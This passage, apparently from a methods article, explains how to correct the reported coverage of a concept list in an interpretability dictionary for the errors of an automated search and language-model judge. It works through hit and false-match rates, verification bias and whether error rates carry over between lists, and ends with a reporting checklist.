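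Checking 75 matches and 25 unmatched concepts, in proportion to the list, would narrow the margin from about 7.9 percentage points with an even split to 6.2. Checking a random 100 of the 200 concepts, ignoring the search results, would give a margin of 6.9 points, which is also better than the even split. So if only the total matters, the search adds little once somebody has checked 100 concepts by activation. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they compared language model judges with people on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for its corrected results to be more precise than the human labels alone.

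The even split instead has the advantage of letting the auditor find all ten misses and the reasons for them. An auditor who checked only five unmatched concepts would have had a 31% chance of finding no misses.

### The relation between reported and true coverage

The audit also measures how the search behaves. Its hit rate, *s*, is the share of present concepts that it matches, and its false-match rate, *f*, is the share of absent concepts that it matches:

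$$s = \frac{105}{115} \approx 0.91, \qquad f = \frac{45}{85} \approx 0.53$$

The false-match rate is the share of the 85 absent concepts that the search reported as found, which is more than half. It is higher than the share of matches that are wrong (45 out of 150, or 30%) because its denominator includes only the absent concepts.

Now let *c* be the true coverage and *r* the reported coverage. A matched concept is either present, in which case the search found it at rate *s*, or absent, in which case the search wrongly matched it at rate *f*. Adding the two groups gives

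$$r = s\,c + f\,(1 - c) = f + (s - f)\,c$$

and solving for *c* gives

$$c = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language model judges. With the rates above, *r* = 0.75 necessarily gives back *c* = 0.575 because the rates came from the same audit.

The formula is more interesting for a second list. Suppose the same search reports 60% on it, and nobody audits the matches. If the error rates are the same, the true coverage is

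$$c = \frac{0.60 - 0.529}{0.913 - 0.529} \approx 0.18$$

The reported figures, 75% and 60%, differ by 15 percentage points, but the corrected ones, 57.5% and 18%, differ by 39. Most of the reported coverage on the second list would come from false matches. A search like this gives a reported coverage of 53% for a list with no concepts in the dictionary and 91% for a list with all of them. Reported coverage therefore rises by only 38 points as true coverage goes from 0 to 100%, so each point of difference in *r* represents about 2.6 points in *c*.

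The same compression magnifies errors in the audit. The 95% interval for the true share of matches that hold runs from about 60% to about 80%. The corrected figure for the second list is roughly zero at the bottom of that interval and 35% at the top. The 18% is therefore a very rough estimate, even if the error rates carry over perfectly.

The reported figure isn't always too high. Misses and false matches cancel exactly when

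$$c = \frac{f}{f + (1 - s)}$$

which here is about 86%. The search overstates coverage on any list below that and understates it on any list above.

The formula can also give impossible negative estimates. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical tests, this happens when the reported share is below the false-match rate. Here, a reported coverage of 50% would be corrected to −8%. With a small audit, a negative estimate may be noise around a true value near zero, but it can also mean that the value used for *f* is too high for this list.

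### Weighting the audit back to the whole list

Calculating *s* and *f* directly from the audited concepts would give the wrong result. The search had matched 35 of the 45 concepts that proved present, which would make *s* 0.78, and 15 of the 55 that proved absent, which would make *f* 0.27. With these values, the formula would turn the reported 75% into 94.5% instead of 57.5%.

The error arises because the auditor checked every unmatched concept but only a third of the matches. Each audited match represents three on the list, so the auditor has to multiply the 35 and the 15 by three before calculating the rates. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, describe it in a study of prostate cancer screening, where doctors mostly took biopsies from participants with a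 positive test. When positive results are checked more often, the bias usually has the opposite effect, making a test look better at finding disease than it is.

Of the 403 participants with complete results, 166 had a biopsy, and only one of those had been negative on all three screening tests, so any estimate of the cancers that all three tests missed depended on one person. A coverage audit that checks 100 matches and one unmatched concept has the same weakness. Day and colleagues relay the recommendation to verify a random share of the negative cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, reports that the standard corrections work poorly when there are few false negatives, the medical equivalent of misses.

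### Why error rates may not carry over

The 18% depends on the assumption that *s* and *f* are the same for both lists. Someone might just as naturally assume that 70% of matches hold and 20% of unmatched concepts are present, as on the first list. The second list would then correct to

$$0.60 \times 0.70 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.50$$

Both corrections use the same audit, but one gives 18% and the other 50%. Lee and colleagues argue for the one that gives 18%. The share of positive decisions that are correct depends on how common true cases are, so it changes between datasets even if the judge behaves the same way. If true coverage on the second list is 18%, only about 28% of its matches would be correct. The hit rate and false-match rate avoid this problem, and in simulations Lee and colleagues' correction stayed accurate when the share of true cases changed.

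But the search may behave differently from one list to another. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a medical test's error rates depend on who takes it, partly because conditions similar to the target disease cause false positives. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, where some are in the first weeks. Similarly, London boroughs are closely related concepts, so one broad latent can produce false matches for a whole list of them. That latent would have far fewer chances to produce false matches in a list with one city, one metal and one emotion, so *f* should be lower.

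Broad phrasing by the explainer or a larger dictionary can also raise *f*, and technical names can lower *s*. Even a modest change has a large effect on corrected coverage. If the second list's false-match rate were 0.45 instead of 0.53, its corrected coverage would rise from 18% to 32%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates measured on one model's answers can be badly misleading when applied to another's. Fiedler had language models judge answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions. On biology questions, *s* − *f* for one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.38 with Qwen's answers but only 0.09 with Gemma's. In one subject, applying the error rates from one model's answers to both models gave a confident result that favored the wrong model.

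In a simulation where *s* − *f* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared rates made the comparison between the models less accurate. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting *s* − *f* for each model, with an interval, and treating corrected figures with more caution the smaller *s* − *f* is. In the worked example, *s* − *f* is 0.38, with a range of about 0.30 to 0.50 from the audit's sampling error alone.

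Comparing two dictionaries on the same list requires the same precaution. A researcher can audit both, or at least check enough matches in each to see whether the error rates are similar. A small audit could easily miss a difference that matters, so finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the rates are equal.

When a second audit isn't possible, the researcher can at least state the assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper are similar. The researchers measured the judge's error rates on pairs involving AI reviews, and they call applying those rates to pairs of human reviews "a plausible but untested assumption". They also calculated their intervals by resampling whole papers, because pairs from one paper are not independent. Resampling whole categories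 would do the same for a concept list if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the listed concepts.

### What to report

To interpret a coverage count, a reader needs to know how it was produced. The table lists what a report should include, with entries for the invented list of 200.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Explainer | The name and version of the language model, and the number, length and activation strengths of the snippets it received |
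| Search rule | The 20 most similar descriptions for each concept by embedding, plus all word matches, then a language model judge |
| Threshold or rubric | The embedding model and any similarity cut-off, the judge's full prompt, and the treatment of vague descriptions |
| Credit rule | Narrower descriptions count and broader ones don't, with no more than one concept per latent |
| Reported coverage | 150 of 200, or 75% |
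| Audit of matches | 35 of 50 hold, chosen at random |
| Audit of unmatched concepts | 10 of 50 present, all checked by activation |
| Agreement | Two judges agreed on 32 of 40 matches (kappa 0.56) |
| Corrected coverage | 57.5%, with a 95% interval of 50% to 65% |

The researcher also needs to identify the dictionary by model, layer and version, and to report how many of its latents have a description. The concept list should appear in full, with its glosses and aliases and the reason for dropping any entry.

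The most useful addition is a file with one row per concept, listing each matching latent's number and description and the result of any audit. Another researcher can then test a different sample, apply a stricter credit rule, or run new sentences through the latents, without repeating the search.
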